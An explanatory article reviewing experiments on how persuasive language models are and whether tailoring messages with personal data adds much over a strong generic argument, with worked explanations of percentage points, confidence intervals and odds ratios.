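# Generic argument and personalization in AI persuasion: which features change minds, and which safeguards follow

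## The claim, and how persuasion is measured

AI persuasion is the use of artificial intelligence to change what people think or do. Most research on it concerns large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. These models learn from very large amounts of text. They can write leaflets and advertisements, or argue for a position in conversation and answer objections. Researchers have tested both uses in controlled experiments since the early 2020s, mostly on political opinions and health, and more recently on charitable giving.

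Public worry has centred on personalization, which means tailoring a message to its recipient with data such as age, party, personality or stated opinion. When campaigns or companies do this for small groups or individuals, it is usually called microtargeting. The term became famous through widely publicized claims that the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had targeted voters in the 2016 EU referendum and US presidential election.

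Microtargeting used to be expensive because someone had to profile voters and then write for each of them. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2024), in *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models*, argued that language models remove this obstacle because they can infer personal traits from data such as Facebook likes and tailor messages to them. Scientific American's *Political Ads Tailored to Voters’ Personalities Could Transform the Electoral Landscape* raised the same concern about election advertising. Lachman (2026), in an essay for Toronto Metropolitan University, described a pitch "informed by the most intimate details of your life". In an example from The Tyee's *AI Chatbot Might Be Manipulating Behaviour* (2026), a nurse has told an employer's chatbot about poor sleep, burnout and the cost of a divorce. When the short-staffed hospital offers shifts at a reduced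 rate, the nurse asks the chatbot whether to take them. The chatbot has enough information to pick the argument that will work on this nurse.

Some researchers still hold this view. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026), a paper from October, calls personalization "a decisive factor".

### The argument in four premises

The rival claim is that a strong generic argument, written without data about the recipient, produces most of the persuasive effect, and that tailoring adds a little. If so, chatbots would keep most of their persuasive power under a rule that only keeps personal data away from them. This reasoning depends on four premises.

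1. *Personal data add little to a strong generic argument.* This is a claim about a difference. The same model argues for the same position with and without a file on the recipient, and the two results come out close together. Tailored messages may still persuade people; they just don't persuade them much more than good untailored ones.
2. *The effect comes from features that every recipient meets.* Ruling out one cause does not identify another. The candidates include the sheer number of factual-looking claims, the figures and sources that look like support, confident wording and fluent style. Someone has to vary these features and watch what happens to opinion.
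3. *The pattern holds where influence does harm.* Most of the evidence comes from paid volunteers who discussed public policy for a few minutes. A fraud, a covert election campaign or the nurse's employer would differ in stakes, in duration and in the kind of data on hand, and tailoring could matter more there.
4. *Safeguards should act where the effect arises.* This is a practical principle, which no experiment can establish. It can fail even if everything before it is true. The largest cause may be hard to regulate without also suppressing honest argument, while a minor cause may be cheap to remove. People also have reasons to keep their data private that have nothing to do with persuasion.

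### How an experiment isolates persuasion

Suppose a person rates a policy at 50 out of 100, talks to a chatbot, and then rates it at 60. The chatbot did not necessarily cause the whole increase. People's answers vary when they are asked the same question twice, some people try to please the researchers, and some think carefully about the issue for the first time during the study. To measure the chatbot's effect on this person, researchers would need to know what the person would have answered without the persuasive conversation, which nobody can observe.

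To solve this problem, researchers randomly assign people either to talk to the persuasive chatbot or to join a control group, which does something neutral instead. With enough people, the two groups will be about equal in age, party and stubbornness, so a gap between their average opinions at the end comes from either the conversation or luck, and statisticians can estimate the role of luck. The persuasive effect is the average opinion of the exposed group minus that of the control group, usually in percentage points (pp) on a 0 to 100 scale. If the exposed group ends at 62 and the control group at 53, the effect is 9 pp.

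Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) used this method on an unusually large scale in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*. The team, led from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) and several universities, ran three studies with British adults between December 2024 and May 2025 and published them in *Science* in December 2025. In total, 42,357 different people took part. The usual headline figure of 76,977 participants is higher because some people took part in more than one study.

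Each participant first passed a short writing test, gave some personal details and received one of 707 political positions at random. One was that the UK should reach net zero carbon emissions by 2050 even if food, fuel and housing cost more as a result. Participants rated their position on three 0 to 100 items (whether they supported it, whether it was a bad idea, whether it would have good consequences) and wrote down their reasons. The researchers reverse-scored the second item and averaged the three.

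In the first study, the computer then randomly assigned 75% of participants to a political conversation, 5% to read a single persuasive message of about 200 words, and 20% to a control group, most of whom chatted with an AI about a topic such as dogs, cats or iPhones. It also picked the model at random. The three studies used 19 models in total, from very small open models to GPT-4.5 and Grok-3, which were among the most advanced at the time. In separate draws, the computer chose whether the model would receive data about the participant and, in most of the political conversations, which of eight prompts (written instructions that tell a model how to behave) it would get.

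The basic prompt instructed the model only to be as persuasive as possible. The information prompt instructed it to lead with facts, studies and expert opinion, preferably new to the listener. Three other prompts each specified a different strategy: storytelling, appeals to social norms, or debate-style argument with rebuttals. Under deep canvassing, the model first asked about the other person's views and listened, and under moral reframing, it tied the policy to that person's values. The eighth prompt described all these strategies and let the model mix them.

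The conversation then ran for 2 to 10 turns. Participants could leave after the second turn and keep their fee, but the average political conversation lasted 7 turns and 9 minutes. Afterwards, everyone rated the same three items again.

Because the draws were independent, one conversation could count in several comparisons at once: one model against another, the information prompt against the basic prompt, and personal data against none. These comparisons between persuasive conversations measure how much one feature adds, whereas comparisons with the control group measure how much a conversation persuades overall. The dispute over tailoring depends on the effect of a single feature.

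Even a "generic" chatbot, with no data on a person gathered beforehand, can tailor its answers to what that person types, which is called responsiveness. The deep canvassing and moral reframing prompts even instructed the model to seek out the person's views or values and build on them. The group without personal data therefore did not receive one fixed text, so a small gain from personal data does not show how much responsiveness contributes. It may contribute a lot, since GPT-4.5's static message moved opinion by 6.9 percentage points and a conversation with the same model added another 3.6.

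Hackenburg and colleagues used a convenience sample from Prolific, a platform for paid surveys. Reweighting it to match the UK population by age, sex and education barely changed the results. This suggests that the sample's demographics had little effect, but it doesn't show whether people would sit through such a conversation unpaid, which is the larger question. AISI said in *How do AI models persuade?*, its summary for general readers, that there was little evidence so far of anyone using these systems for malicious persuasion at scale.

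### Points, percentages, intervals and odds

The same result can look large or small depending on whether it is reported in percentage points or as a relative change. In the UK experiment, the information prompt moved opinion by 10.60 pp and the basic prompt by 8.34 pp. The gain is about 2.3 pp, or 27% of the basic prompt's effect. A reader who mistakes 27% for 27 points will overestimate the gain about twelvefold. This mistake is easy to make because Beckwith's press summary, *Study reveals 'levers' driving the political persuasiveness of AI chatbots*, gave only the percentage and described the increase as dramatic.

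Personal data added 0.43 percentage points (pp) in the same experiment, about 5% of the 9.4 pp average effect and roughly a fifth of the information prompt's gain over the basic prompt. These figures can be compared fairly because they share a scale and come from the same set of studies. Comparing a percentage from one paper with percentage points from another would be much less fair.

An average effect of 9.4 percentage points could mean that everyone moved about nine points, or that a fifth of people moved 47 points and the rest not at all. It does not mean that 9.4% of people changed their minds. The average also depends on who is in the sample. It was 15.2 points among people who initially disagreed with the position and so had more room to move.

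Random assignment makes the groups alike only on average, so the estimate from any single experiment is likely to be slightly off. A confidence interval shows how far off it is likely to be. Researchers calculate a 95% interval by a method that would capture the true value in about 95 of 100 repetitions. For the gain from personal data, the interval runs from 0.22 to 0.64 pp. It excludes zero, so personal data did help. The gain is small, because even the upper end of its interval is far below the interval for the information prompt's advantage, 1.84 to 2.75 pp. A smaller experiment could have left the size of the gain unclear. The interval accounts only for chance differences between the groups. It doesn't show whether Hackenburg and colleagues chose the right personal data, or whether another method would have used the data better.

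Other experiments report odds, which are harder to read. Odds are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, so a 50% chance means odds of 1 and a 75% chance means odds of 3. An odds ratio is the odds in one group divided by the odds in another. Salvi and colleagues had 820 people debate either another person or GPT-4 for ten minutes, and sometimes gave one side the opponent's personal details. People who debated GPT-4 when it had their details had 81.7% higher odds of ending up closer to their opponent's view than people who debated another human, an odds ratio of 1.817.

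That ratio would raise a person's chance of moving from 50% to about 64.5%, or from 20% to about 31%. The interval was wide, from 26.3% to 161.4% higher odds, so a 50% chance could rise to anywhere between 56% and 72%.

The comparison group matters even more than the unit. The 81.7% figure compares GPT-4 *with* personal data to humans *without* it, so both the persuader and the data differ. GPT-4 without personal data had 21.3% higher odds than the humans, a difference that was not statistically distinguishable from zero. Any effect of the data on GPT-4's persuasiveness is the difference between those two results. *Successive Training Stages* bases the word "decisive" on the later, published version of the first figure, 81.2%, which is weak support because it also combines the two changes.

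### How persuasive current models are

Until 2025 the best summary was that models persuade about as well as people do. In *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*, Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025) pooled seven studies, with 17,422 participants, that compared models with human persuaders. Because the studies used different scales, the researchers converted the results to Hedges' g, the difference between two group averages divided by the typical spread of individual scores. Researchers often treat 0.2 as a small effect. The pooled value was 0.02, with an interval from −0.048 to 0.093, so there was no detectable difference between models and humans. The models may still have changed people's minds, since the humans they were compared with were also trying to persuade.

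The studies' results varied considerably. Hölbling and colleagues estimated that about three quarters of this variation reflected real differences in models, topics and formats rather than chance. Their search ended in May 2025 and covered models from GPT-3 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Seven of the twelve comparisons used a single written message rather than a conversation. Only one study used personal data, which is too few to draw conclusions about tailoring.

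Taherinezhad, Maier and colleagues (2026) later addressed the same question in *AutoSynthesis* and got a higher figure, a g of 0.143 from eight studies, with an interval from 0.059 to 0.226. They were testing a system of AI agents that carries out a meta-analysis by itself, and the earlier meta-analysis's lead author judged one of the eight studies irrelevant, so the result is better evidence about automated reviewing than about persuasion.

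Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, tested models up to GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 in conversations with British participants between October 2025 and May 2026. The models moved opinion by about 13.9 percentage points relative to a control group, compared with 4.7 points for ordinary people and 8.3 points for elite competitive debaters. The earlier finding that AI and humans are equally persuasive no longer holds, at least for text conversations about policy.

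The 9.4 pp average included very small models and some poor prompts, whereas the 13.9 pp average comes from 2026 experiments on opinion that used only leading models, all with the information prompt, in conversations that lasted a median of 14 minutes. The difference between the two averages therefore doesn't measure one year of progress in AI. Closer comparisons from the earlier experiment are the 10.60 pp for the information prompt across all models, and an estimate of 15.9 pp for the most persuasive combinations of model, prompt, training and personal data. All of these figures describe opinion straight after the conversation. Five to ten months after the 2026 experiments, the effect among participants who replied to a follow-up had shrunk from 12.9 pp to 1.9 pp.

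## Personalization: what is tailored, and when tailoring can help

Personalization covers several practices, which use different data and can fail for different reasons. The oldest is choosing among ready-made messages. A campaign produces a handful of advertisements, sorts voters by a trait such as party or age, and shows each group the advertisement it expects to work best. The campaign writes nothing for individual voters, so it can test every advertisement in advance.

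A language model can also write a new message from a person's traits. In *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) had GPT-4 do this live for thousands of Americans. Participants reported ten attributes, including age, religion, occupation and party. The researchers put between one and nine of these into a prompt and asked for an argument of about 200 words. They also told the model not to mention the attributes, so that readers wouldn't notice the tailoring.

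Other persuaders work from what a person already thinks about the issue. For some participants in the UK experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues gave the model the person's opening ratings and written reasons. If someone had written that net zero would push up heating bills, the model could address that concern directly. From age or party alone, it could only have guessed at the objection.

Software can also infer traits or passing states from behaviour. Simchon and colleagues (2024), in *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*, measured participants' personality with questionnaires, but noted that software could infer it from the text people consume. Kellogg Insight's *Is AI Mastering the Art of Persuasion?* (2026), an article about a research framework by Jacob Teeny and Sandra Matz, lists other sources for such inferences, including clicks, social media posts and chat histories,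 in which people often confide. According to the article, demographic data may be too broad to be very useful, and more precise data on values and preferences should work better.

The UK gain of 0.43 pp from personal data covers only some of these kinds of tailoring. Hackenburg and colleagues tried three methods. One put participants' opinions and reasons into the prompt. The other two added nine demographic and political facts and used the data to train either the model itself or a second model that picked the most promising reply. None of the methods added more than 1 pp. The study did not test inferred personality or a long chat history like the one in the nurse example.

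### Responsiveness and three hard cases

Responsiveness differs from all the practices above because the chatbot only answers what a person says during the conversation. Its effect is hard to isolate. In the UK experiment, conversations persuaded more than static messages, but nine minutes of conversation also leave room for far more argument than a 200-word message. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle et al., 2025) tested customization and interaction separately, and neither clearly beat a single generic message.

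The line between responsiveness and personalization is not always obvious, for example when a chatbot answers objections without knowing whose they are. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (2026), 2,144 Americans each had a three-round conversation with ChatGPT about an economic question. The model's prompt contained the question, the person's answer and an instruction to persuade truthfully, but not the person's age, party or personality. Strictly speaking, the answer is one piece of personal data, because the researchers collected it before the conversation. Any use ChatGPT made of the objections that people typed afterwards was responsiveness.

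A debunking dialogue built around a person's own belief is harder to classify. In *Dialogues on Democracy*, Hopkins, Costello and colleagues (2026) recruited Republicans who endorsed claims of fraud in the 2020 US presidential election. Participants described what they believed and why, and rated how sure they were. The chatbot received these answers before the conversation began. That makes the dialogue personalized, but the same exchange would count as responsive if the chatbot had asked for the belief in its opening message. A ban on stored personal data would stop only the first version.

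In the first of their two studies, Hopkins and colleagues also tested whether tailoring arguments to participants' values helped, and found no detectable benefit. The information-tailored chatbot worked only from the participant's stated belief. The values-tailored chatbot also received a summary of the participant's values and was told to fit its arguments to them unobtrusively. Belief that fraud had changed the result ended 1.32 points higher on a 0 to 100 scale in the values-tailored group, with a 95% interval of roughly −1.2 to 3.9.

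This experiment can't show whether knowing the participant's belief helped, because every chatbot that discussed the election had that information. That includes the comparison chatbot, which was told not to use counterevidence or reasoned argument. Testing the effect would require a chatbot that presents the facts about the election without any briefing on the participant.

The third hard case is a system that adapts to body signals. In *Sensed but Not Told*, Wei, Qu and colleagues (2026) gave a chatbot heart-rate and pupil-size data from a virtual-reality headset. Like an objection, such data arrive during the conversation, but the person never chose to communicate them. Adapting to them therefore counts as personalization, even though the person's state may change within minutes.

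Twenty-four participants each held four spoken conversations with GPT-4 Turbo, which argued against opinions they held. During the first two, they did not know the chatbot could receive their signals, and they rated its persuasiveness at 3.75 out of 7 when it had the signals and 2.33 when it didn't. Across all four, opinions moved 0.57 points further toward the chatbot's position when it had the signals (interval 0.06 to 1.07). On a seven-point scale, that difference equals almost 10 points out of 100, much larger than the UK gain from personal data.

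These results should not all be attributed to the body signals. The sample was tiny, and the sensing version also had instructions to infer the participant's state and choose a suitable tone. It also asked questions less often, with a question mark in an average of 68% of its replies per conversation, against 92% without sensing. A more assertive style might have worked on these participants regardless of their pulse. Wei and colleagues could have tested this by keeping the instructions and supplying another person's pulse data.

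### Why differing responses are not enough

Even accurate data are useless for tailoring if everyone responds best to the same message. Salvi and colleagues point out in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025), the published version of their debate experiment, that microtargeting relies on the disputed assumption that groups respond differently to the same message. Shchetkina and Berman showed in *When Is Heterogeneity Actionable for Personalization?* (2024) that the best message must also differ from one group to another.

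In an invented example, a campaign has two messages and an audience of two equal groups. The numbers are the points by which opinion moves.

| What the campaign sends | Group 1 | Group 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Message A to everyone | 8 | 4 | 6 |
| Message B to everyone | 5 | 6 | 5.5 |
| The better message to each group | 8 | 6 | 7 |
| The better message to 75% of each group | 7.25 | 5.5 | 6.375 |
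| The worse message to each group | 5 | 4 | 4.5 |

The best single message is A, with an average of 6. Perfect matching raises the average to 7, a gain of 1 point. In practice, the campaign will put some people in the wrong group. If it classifies 75% of each group correctly, a quarter of group 1 gets B and a quarter of group 2 gets A. Group 1 then averages 0.75 × 8 + 0.25 × 5 = 7.25, and group 2 averages 0.75 × 6 + 0.25 × 4 = 5.5. The gain over sending everyone A falls to about 0.4 points.

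More generally, if the campaign classifies a share *p* of people correctly, the average is 4.5 + 2.5*p*. This equals 6 when *p* is 0.6, so a campaign that classifies fewer than 60% of people correctly would do better to send everyone A.

Now suppose that B moves group 2 by only 3 points instead of 6. A is then the best message for both groups, so the gain from matching is zero. A still moves one group twice as far as the other, but that difference doesn't help the campaign choose a message.

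Shchetkina and Berman make the same point with two imaginary experiments on a company's text messages. Income affects customers' responses to each message in the same way in both experiments. In one, the messages bring in 24.5 and 26.5 on average, and matching customers to messages raises this to 26.9. In the other, the averages are 19.5 and 31.5, and matching adds nothing because the stronger message does better at every income level. Similarly, a generic argument that is far better than the alternatives can make tailoring redundant.

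Shchetkina and Berman then looked at two large trials of messages encouraging flu vaccination, one with 22 messages and the other with 19. Matching people to messages improved on the best single message by 4% in the first trial and 18% in the second, a difference they attributed largely to the second trial's richer data on participants. But in both trials, their model predicted that matching would help more if different messages appealed to different people, since it hardly matters which reminder people get if the same people respond to every one.

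A language model can write new messages instead of choosing between two existing ones, but it faces similar problems. Hackenburg and Margetts found that messages tailored by GPT-4 did no better overall than generic ones, and they suggested three explanations. The most persuasive case may rest on broadly appealing features of the issue, so that one message is best for nearly everyone. GPT-4 may also be wrong about what a group believes, which has much the same effect as putting people in the wrong group. Finally, it may write for, say, the average Democrat and produce a stereotyped message that puts off actual Democrats.

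### Advertising research before AI

Political scientists debated how much people differ in their responses to persuasion well before anyone used language models for it. In *The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context*, Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020) tested 49 advertisements from the 2016 US presidential campaign on 34,000 people, in 59 experiments between March and November 2016. Each week they randomly assigned people to watch either campaign advertisements or a car insurance advertisement, then asked them about the candidates.

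On average, an advertisement shifted a candidate's favourability in the intended direction by 0.05 points on a five-point scale. The effect was similarly small among Democrats, Republicans and independents, and in battleground states and elsewhere. Democrats responded more to pro-Democratic advertisements than to pro-Republican ones, which suggests some matching, but Republicans showed no such pattern. Coppock and colleagues concluded that campaigns should think carefully before paying for expensive targeting. But they did not measure personality or moral values, so their results do not show whether targeting those traits would work.

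*How experiments help campaigns persuade voters* (Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues, 2024) analysed 617 advertisements that US campaigns had tested on more than 500,000 respondents. It found that the differences between advertisements, though small, were large enough for a campaign to gain by testing its messages and running the best one. The best message from such tests is therefore a stronger baseline for judging tailoring than a message picked at random.

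Tappin, Wittenberg and colleagues (2023) compared targeting with showing everyone the best single advertisement, according to the MIT News article *Study: Microtargeting works, just not the way people think*. They first showed more than 23,000 people video advertisements about the US Citizenship Act (an immigration bill) or universal basic income. They used the results to train a statistical model to predict which advertisement would work best on whom. More than 5,000 new participants then saw the advertisement the model predicted would work best on them, the best single advertisement or a random one, or joined a control group.

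Choosing each person's advertisement by one trait, such as party, was up to 70% more effective than showing everyone the single best advertisement. Using more traits added no benefit. The gain differed substantially between the two policies and was smaller in a second experiment, which simulated a less common kind of campaign.

The study by Tappin and colleagues is the best pre-AI evidence in favour of targeting, and it does not really contradict Coppock and colleagues. A small effect can still be a few points or less after a 70% increase, and opinions about a particular bill may vary in ways that opinions about Donald Trump and Hillary Clinton did not. Tappin and colleagues also knew how thousands of people had reacted to each advertisement, whereas a language model that writes from a profile usually has to guess how people will react. David Rand, one of the researchers, told MIT News that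 real campaigns have a similar problem. A company can see whether its advertisement sold anything, but a campaign rarely gets reliable information about how people voted.

### The false-targeting control

A tailored message may persuade people for reasons unrelated to their personal data. For example, the instruction to tailor may make the model write more vividly. To check this, Hackenburg and Margetts included a false-targeting condition, in which GPT-4 received the same instructions but was given attributes the participant did not have. A young atheist might get a message written for a devout retiree. Correct and false targeting differ only in the accuracy of the data, so a difference in persuasion between them shows that correct data matter.

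A correctly tailored message can be more persuasive than a falsely tailored one but less persuasive than a generic one, so comparing only the first two doesn't show that tailoring is worth doing. On support for NATO, correctly tailored messages moved opinion by 5.62 pp and falsely tailored ones by 0.96 pp, while the generic message, which GPT-4 wrote without any personal data, moved it by 8.37 pp.

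In the invented campaign, perfect matching beats deliberate mismatching by 2.5 points (7 against 4.5), but it beats sending everyone message A by only 1 point. Most of the 2.5-point gap comes from the harm done by sending people the wrong message, which a campaign can avoid by not tailoring.

Several studies that favour personalization compare matched messages with mismatched ones, which makes tailoring look more effective than a comparison with a strong generic message would. Simchon and colleagues estimated that perfectly matched advertisements would persuade 2,490 more people in every 100,000 than advertisements with a typical degree of mismatch, and 11,405 more than the worst-matched advertisements. Both estimates come from people's ratings of how persuasive the advertisements were.

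According to Kellogg Insight, if existing research has a common theme, it is that individualized messages outperform generic ones. But when Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024) tested political messages in *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, they measured how the advantage of liberal messages over conservative ones varied with how liberal participants were. This again compares matched messages with mismatched ones, rather than with generic ones.

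## Experiments that compared tailored with generic messages

Since 2023, several teams have tested tailored messages against generic ones written by the same model, with conflicting results. The larger political experiments found little or no gain from tailoring. A smaller debate experiment found a substantial gain, and studies of donation appeals, abusive posts and genetically modified food gave mixed results.

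### Political experiments that found little gain

In July 2023, Hackenburg and Margetts ran an experiment with 8,587 Americans, using messages written by GPT-4. Each participant was assigned one of four issues: digital privacy, sanctions on China, support for NATO or renewable energy. Of the participants, 64% received a message tailored to them, 16% a generic message, 10% a message tailored to traits they did not have, and 10% no message. The researchers called the generic version the "best message", but GPT-4 wrote it in a single attempt, and nobody tested several drafts to choose the most persuasive, as a campaign might.

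Averaged over the four issues, generic messages moved opinion by 6.20 pp, correctly tailored ones by 4.83 pp and falsely tailored ones by 3.12 pp. To judge the gaps between these figures, the researchers calculated P-values. A P-value is the probability of a gap at least as large as the one observed if the two kinds of message worked equally well. By convention, researchers call a gap statistically significant when its P-value is below 0.05.

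Only the difference between generic and falsely tailored messages passed that test (P = 0.016). The differences between generic and correctly tailored messages (P = 0.226) and between correctly and falsely tailored messages (P = 0.152) did not. So messages written for the wrong kind of person did worse than generic ones. Correctly tailored messages also had a lower average than generic ones, but the experiment does not establish that correct tailoring does harm. The gain from correct tailoring has a rough 95% interval of −3.6 to 0.8 pp, calculated from the P-value. A large benefit is therefore unlikely, but a gain of half a point is consistent with the data.

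The average combines issues with different results. On China, the generic message moved opinion by 11.94 pp and the tailored one by 7.29 pp, a significant difference. On digital privacy, the tailored message moved opinion more (8.02 pp against 6.37 pp), but the difference was not significant. Falsely tailored messages moved it by 8.03 pp, so accurate data can't explain the tailored message's lead. On renewable energy, no message had a detectable effect, perhaps because support was already very high.

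Giving GPT-4 more information about its readers did not measurably improve its messages, which suggests that too little information was not the problem. Each additional attribute added an estimated 0.13 percentage points, which was not distinguishable from zero, and messages based on nine attributes did no better than messages based on one. No single attribute stood out either. Tailored messages did persuade people aged 46 or over more than younger people, but age was one of six characteristics the researchers checked, and checking more subgroups makes it more likely that at least one will differ by chance.

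Argyle and colleagues reached a similar result in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, with two experiments from May 2024. One, on immigration, had 1,862 American participants, and the other, on teachers' political views in the classroom, had 1,819. GPT-4 argued against each person's opinion in one of four ways: a generic message, a message tailored to roughly a dozen background facts about the person, a six-turn conversation that pressed arguments directly, or a six-turn "motivational interview" that drew out the person's own reasons for changing their mind.

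The researchers had predicted that persuasion would increase in that order, but it did not. Nearly every approach moved opinion by about 2.5 to 4 percentage points, and motivational interviewing was often the weakest. The direct conversation was not clearly more persuasive than the generic message either, although GPT-4 had the participant's background facts in that condition too.

With roughly 300 people per condition in each experiment, Argyle and colleagues could reliably detect only differences larger than about 1.5 pp on a 0 to 100 scale. The total effect was 2.5 to 4 pp, so tailoring could have made a message a third more effective and they could still have missed it.

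The team also checked how much tailoring changed the messages. They converted each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its content and wording, and plotted the results. Tailored and generic messages formed separate clusters. But when they had a model summarize each text's main argument in one sentence and plotted the summaries, the clusters overlapped. GPT-4 had mostly made the same argument in different words. This suited the researchers, who wanted to vary customization without varying the quality of the argument. However, if personal data helps persuaders mainly by letting them pick a different argument, this experiment barely tested its value.

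The UK experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues was large enough to detect much smaller gains and gave the models better data for choosing an argument. The first of its three studies used only the prompt method, which gave the model each participant's opinion and reasons.

In the second study, the researchers used fine-tuning, which means further training a model, on examples from about 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations. Roughly half of the examples included personal data. Besides the person's opinion and reasons, these data covered age, gender, education, ideology, party, political knowledge, trust in AI, confidence in the opinion and how much the issue mattered to the person.

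The second and third studies also used a reward model, which was trained to score possible replies by how persuasive they would be. At each turn, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one with the highest score. For a random half of participants, the reward model was given their personal data.

Across the three methods, the average gain was 0.43 pp, and no method exceeded 1 pp in any study. The reward model may have been a weak test, because it could only choose between existing drafts. On models that companies had already trained for chat, the whole selection procedure added just 0.63 pp on average, so personal data had little room to improve the result. The prompt method did not have this limitation, because the model could build its entire case around what the person had written, but its gain was still below 1 pp.

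Hackenburg and Margetts had suggested that personalization might help more in a conversation than in a static message. The UK result gives little support to that idea for policy questions. One possible reason is that a chatbot soon learns from a person's replies most of what it could have learned from a file about them.

### The debate experiment and the 81% figure

The strongest evidence for a gain from tailoring comes from *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*. In the published version, Salvi and colleagues analysed 600 debates with 900 participants. The computer assigned each participant a side, regardless of their opinion, and an opponent, either GPT-4 or another person. In half of the debates, the opponent received six facts about the participant: gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. There were 150 debates for each of the four combinations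 of opponent type and access to these facts.

Compared with humans who had no data, GPT-4's odds of drawing people toward its side were 81.2% higher when it had personal data and 21.9% higher when it didn't. Dividing one odds ratio by the other removes the humans from the comparison and leaves the effect of the data on GPT-4:

1.812 ÷ 1.219 ≈ 1.49

Personal data thus raised GPT-4's odds by about 49%, not 81%. If half of the people who debated the generic version moved toward it, about 60% would have moved toward the personalized version. Salvi and colleagues reported a P-value of 0.04 for this comparison, which implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1.02 to 2.2 for the odds ratio. In the same example, the 60% could range from 50.5% to 69%. The experiment therefore provides some evidence that the data helped but leaves the size of the effect very uncertain.

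In *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, Dalmiere and colleagues describe the larger figure, 81.2%, inconsistently. Their introduction correctly presents it as a comparison of personalized GPT-4 with a human who has no data. Their description of the procedure doesn't mention the human and calls it the gain over "a persuader operating without personalization data". They also used the figure to plan their sample, converting it to a standardized effect of 0.33. The ratio of 1.49 would convert to about 0.22.

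In their own experiment, personalized GPT-4 texts moved opinion no more than a neutral text, and they wrote that they could not reproduce the gain from personalization. But every model in the experiment received personal data, so there was no generic GPT-4 condition, and the experiment could neither reproduce nor refute the gain.

The size of the gain also depends on how good the generic version was. Salvi and colleagues told GPT-4 to write only one or two sentences at each of the three stages, so its whole case was three to six sentences long. A longer argument can cover cost, fairness and safety and let readers respond to whichever they care about. Six sentences leave room for fewer points, and knowing something about the opponent could well help the model choose them. The personalized and generic debates did not differ noticeably in style, so Salvi and colleagues suggested that GPT-4 had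 raised different issues, but they did not test this.

The generic version was also weak in absolute terms. In every combination except GPT-4 with personal data, participants tended to end up closer to the side they had been told to argue, which means they tended to move away from generic GPT-4's position. They had spent ten minutes building a case for their own side, which may have persuaded them. Hackenburg and Margetts's readers had no such task, and their generic message moved opinion by about 6 percentage points. Although both experiments used GPT-4, tailored messages were compared with a much less persuasive generic version in the debate experiment.

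Salvi and colleagues had no false-targeting condition, so some of the gain could come from an extra instruction in the personalized prompt, which told GPT-4 to use the data shrewdly to write more convincing arguments.

Even so, this experiment was randomized and preregistered (the team had published its plan in advance). It measured opinion rather than ratings of a text, and it found a gain with only six basic facts and a simple prompt. Salvi and colleagues argue that personality data or better prompts would probably produce larger effects. Human debaters with the same six facts did no better than those without them, but they had to read and use the information under time pressure.

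### Ratings, donations and genetically modified food

Other positive results come from studies of how persuasive people find a message. In *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*, Simchon and colleagues tailored political advertisements to openness to experience, a personality trait that describes how much someone seeks out the unfamiliar. British participants each rated ten advertisements, then filled in a personality questionnaire.

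In two studies with real Facebook advertisements, estimated persuasiveness fell by 0.07 and 0.08 for each standard deviation of mismatch between the advertisement and the reader. The team then had language models rewrite advertisements for people high or low in openness. With GPT-3, the matching effect was 0.01 and not quite significant. With ChatGPT, it was 0.03, which was significant but less than half the effect for the real advertisements. *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* (Carrella, Simchon and colleagues, 2025) later tested pop-up warnings, which did not remove the benefit of targeting.

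The four studies by Simchon and colleagues had no generic comparison, and they used people's ratings of messages, which are an imperfect guide to persuasion. The researchers defend the ratings with a meta-analysis that found a correlation of 0.41 between ratings and measures of attitudes or intentions. With a correlation of that size, many people can still rate a message highly without changing their minds.

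*Successive Training Stages* reports that the 2024 studies by Matz, Teeny and colleagues had 1,788 participants and covered subjects such as exercise, the environment and charity. Dalmiere and colleagues summarize the result as a significant advantage for personalized over non-personalized ChatGPT messages. That summary overstates the result for at least the political messages, because participants' responses there were compared between matched and mismatched versions.

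*Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg, 2026) compared tailored messages with generic ones and measured donations. In two experiments, with 658 and 642 Americans, each participant saw six posts of up to 280 characters from cancer charities and could divide a 10-cent bonus between the charities and themselves. Some posts were generic, some were tailored to the reader's age group, gender, politics and religiosity, and some were tailored to a different kind of reader. GPT-4.5 wrote half of the posts, and people wrote the other half.

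In the first experiment, tailored posts did not raise significantly more than generic ones, but falsely tailored posts raised less than correctly tailored ones. In the second, tailored posts received 13.7% of the bonus on average, compared with 11.1% for generic posts and 11.0% for falsely tailored posts. This time the gain over generic posts was significant, at about a quarter of a cent per post, or 23% in relative terms. Because the bonus was fixed, the result shows which charity people preferred to support, not whether tailoring would raise the total they give.

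The AI may not have caused the gain. Caffier and colleagues reused GPT-4.5's posts from the first experiment, where tailoring had not helped, but the human writing changed. In the first experiment, students trained in behavioural science wrote for all kinds of readers. In the second, ordinary Americans wrote for people like themselves and competed for a $10 prize.

The donation figures for tailored posts combine both kinds of author, and the statistical test could not separate them. However, readers rated GPT-4.5's tailored and generic posts almost identically on a seven-point scale, at 4.93 and 4.94. They rated posts that it had tailored to the wrong reader lower, at 4.55.

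*Contextualized Counterspeech Can Be More Persuasive Than Generic Counterspeech* (Cima, Miaschi and colleagues, 2026) studies replies that challenge abusive posts or try to calm the people who write them. Llama 2, a small open model from 2023, answered 128 toxic comments from political forums on Reddit. The generic version was given only the toxic comment. Other versions were also given earlier messages in the conversation, the user's past comments or both, and some had additional fine-tuning. Nearly 4,800 people then judged a selection of the replies.

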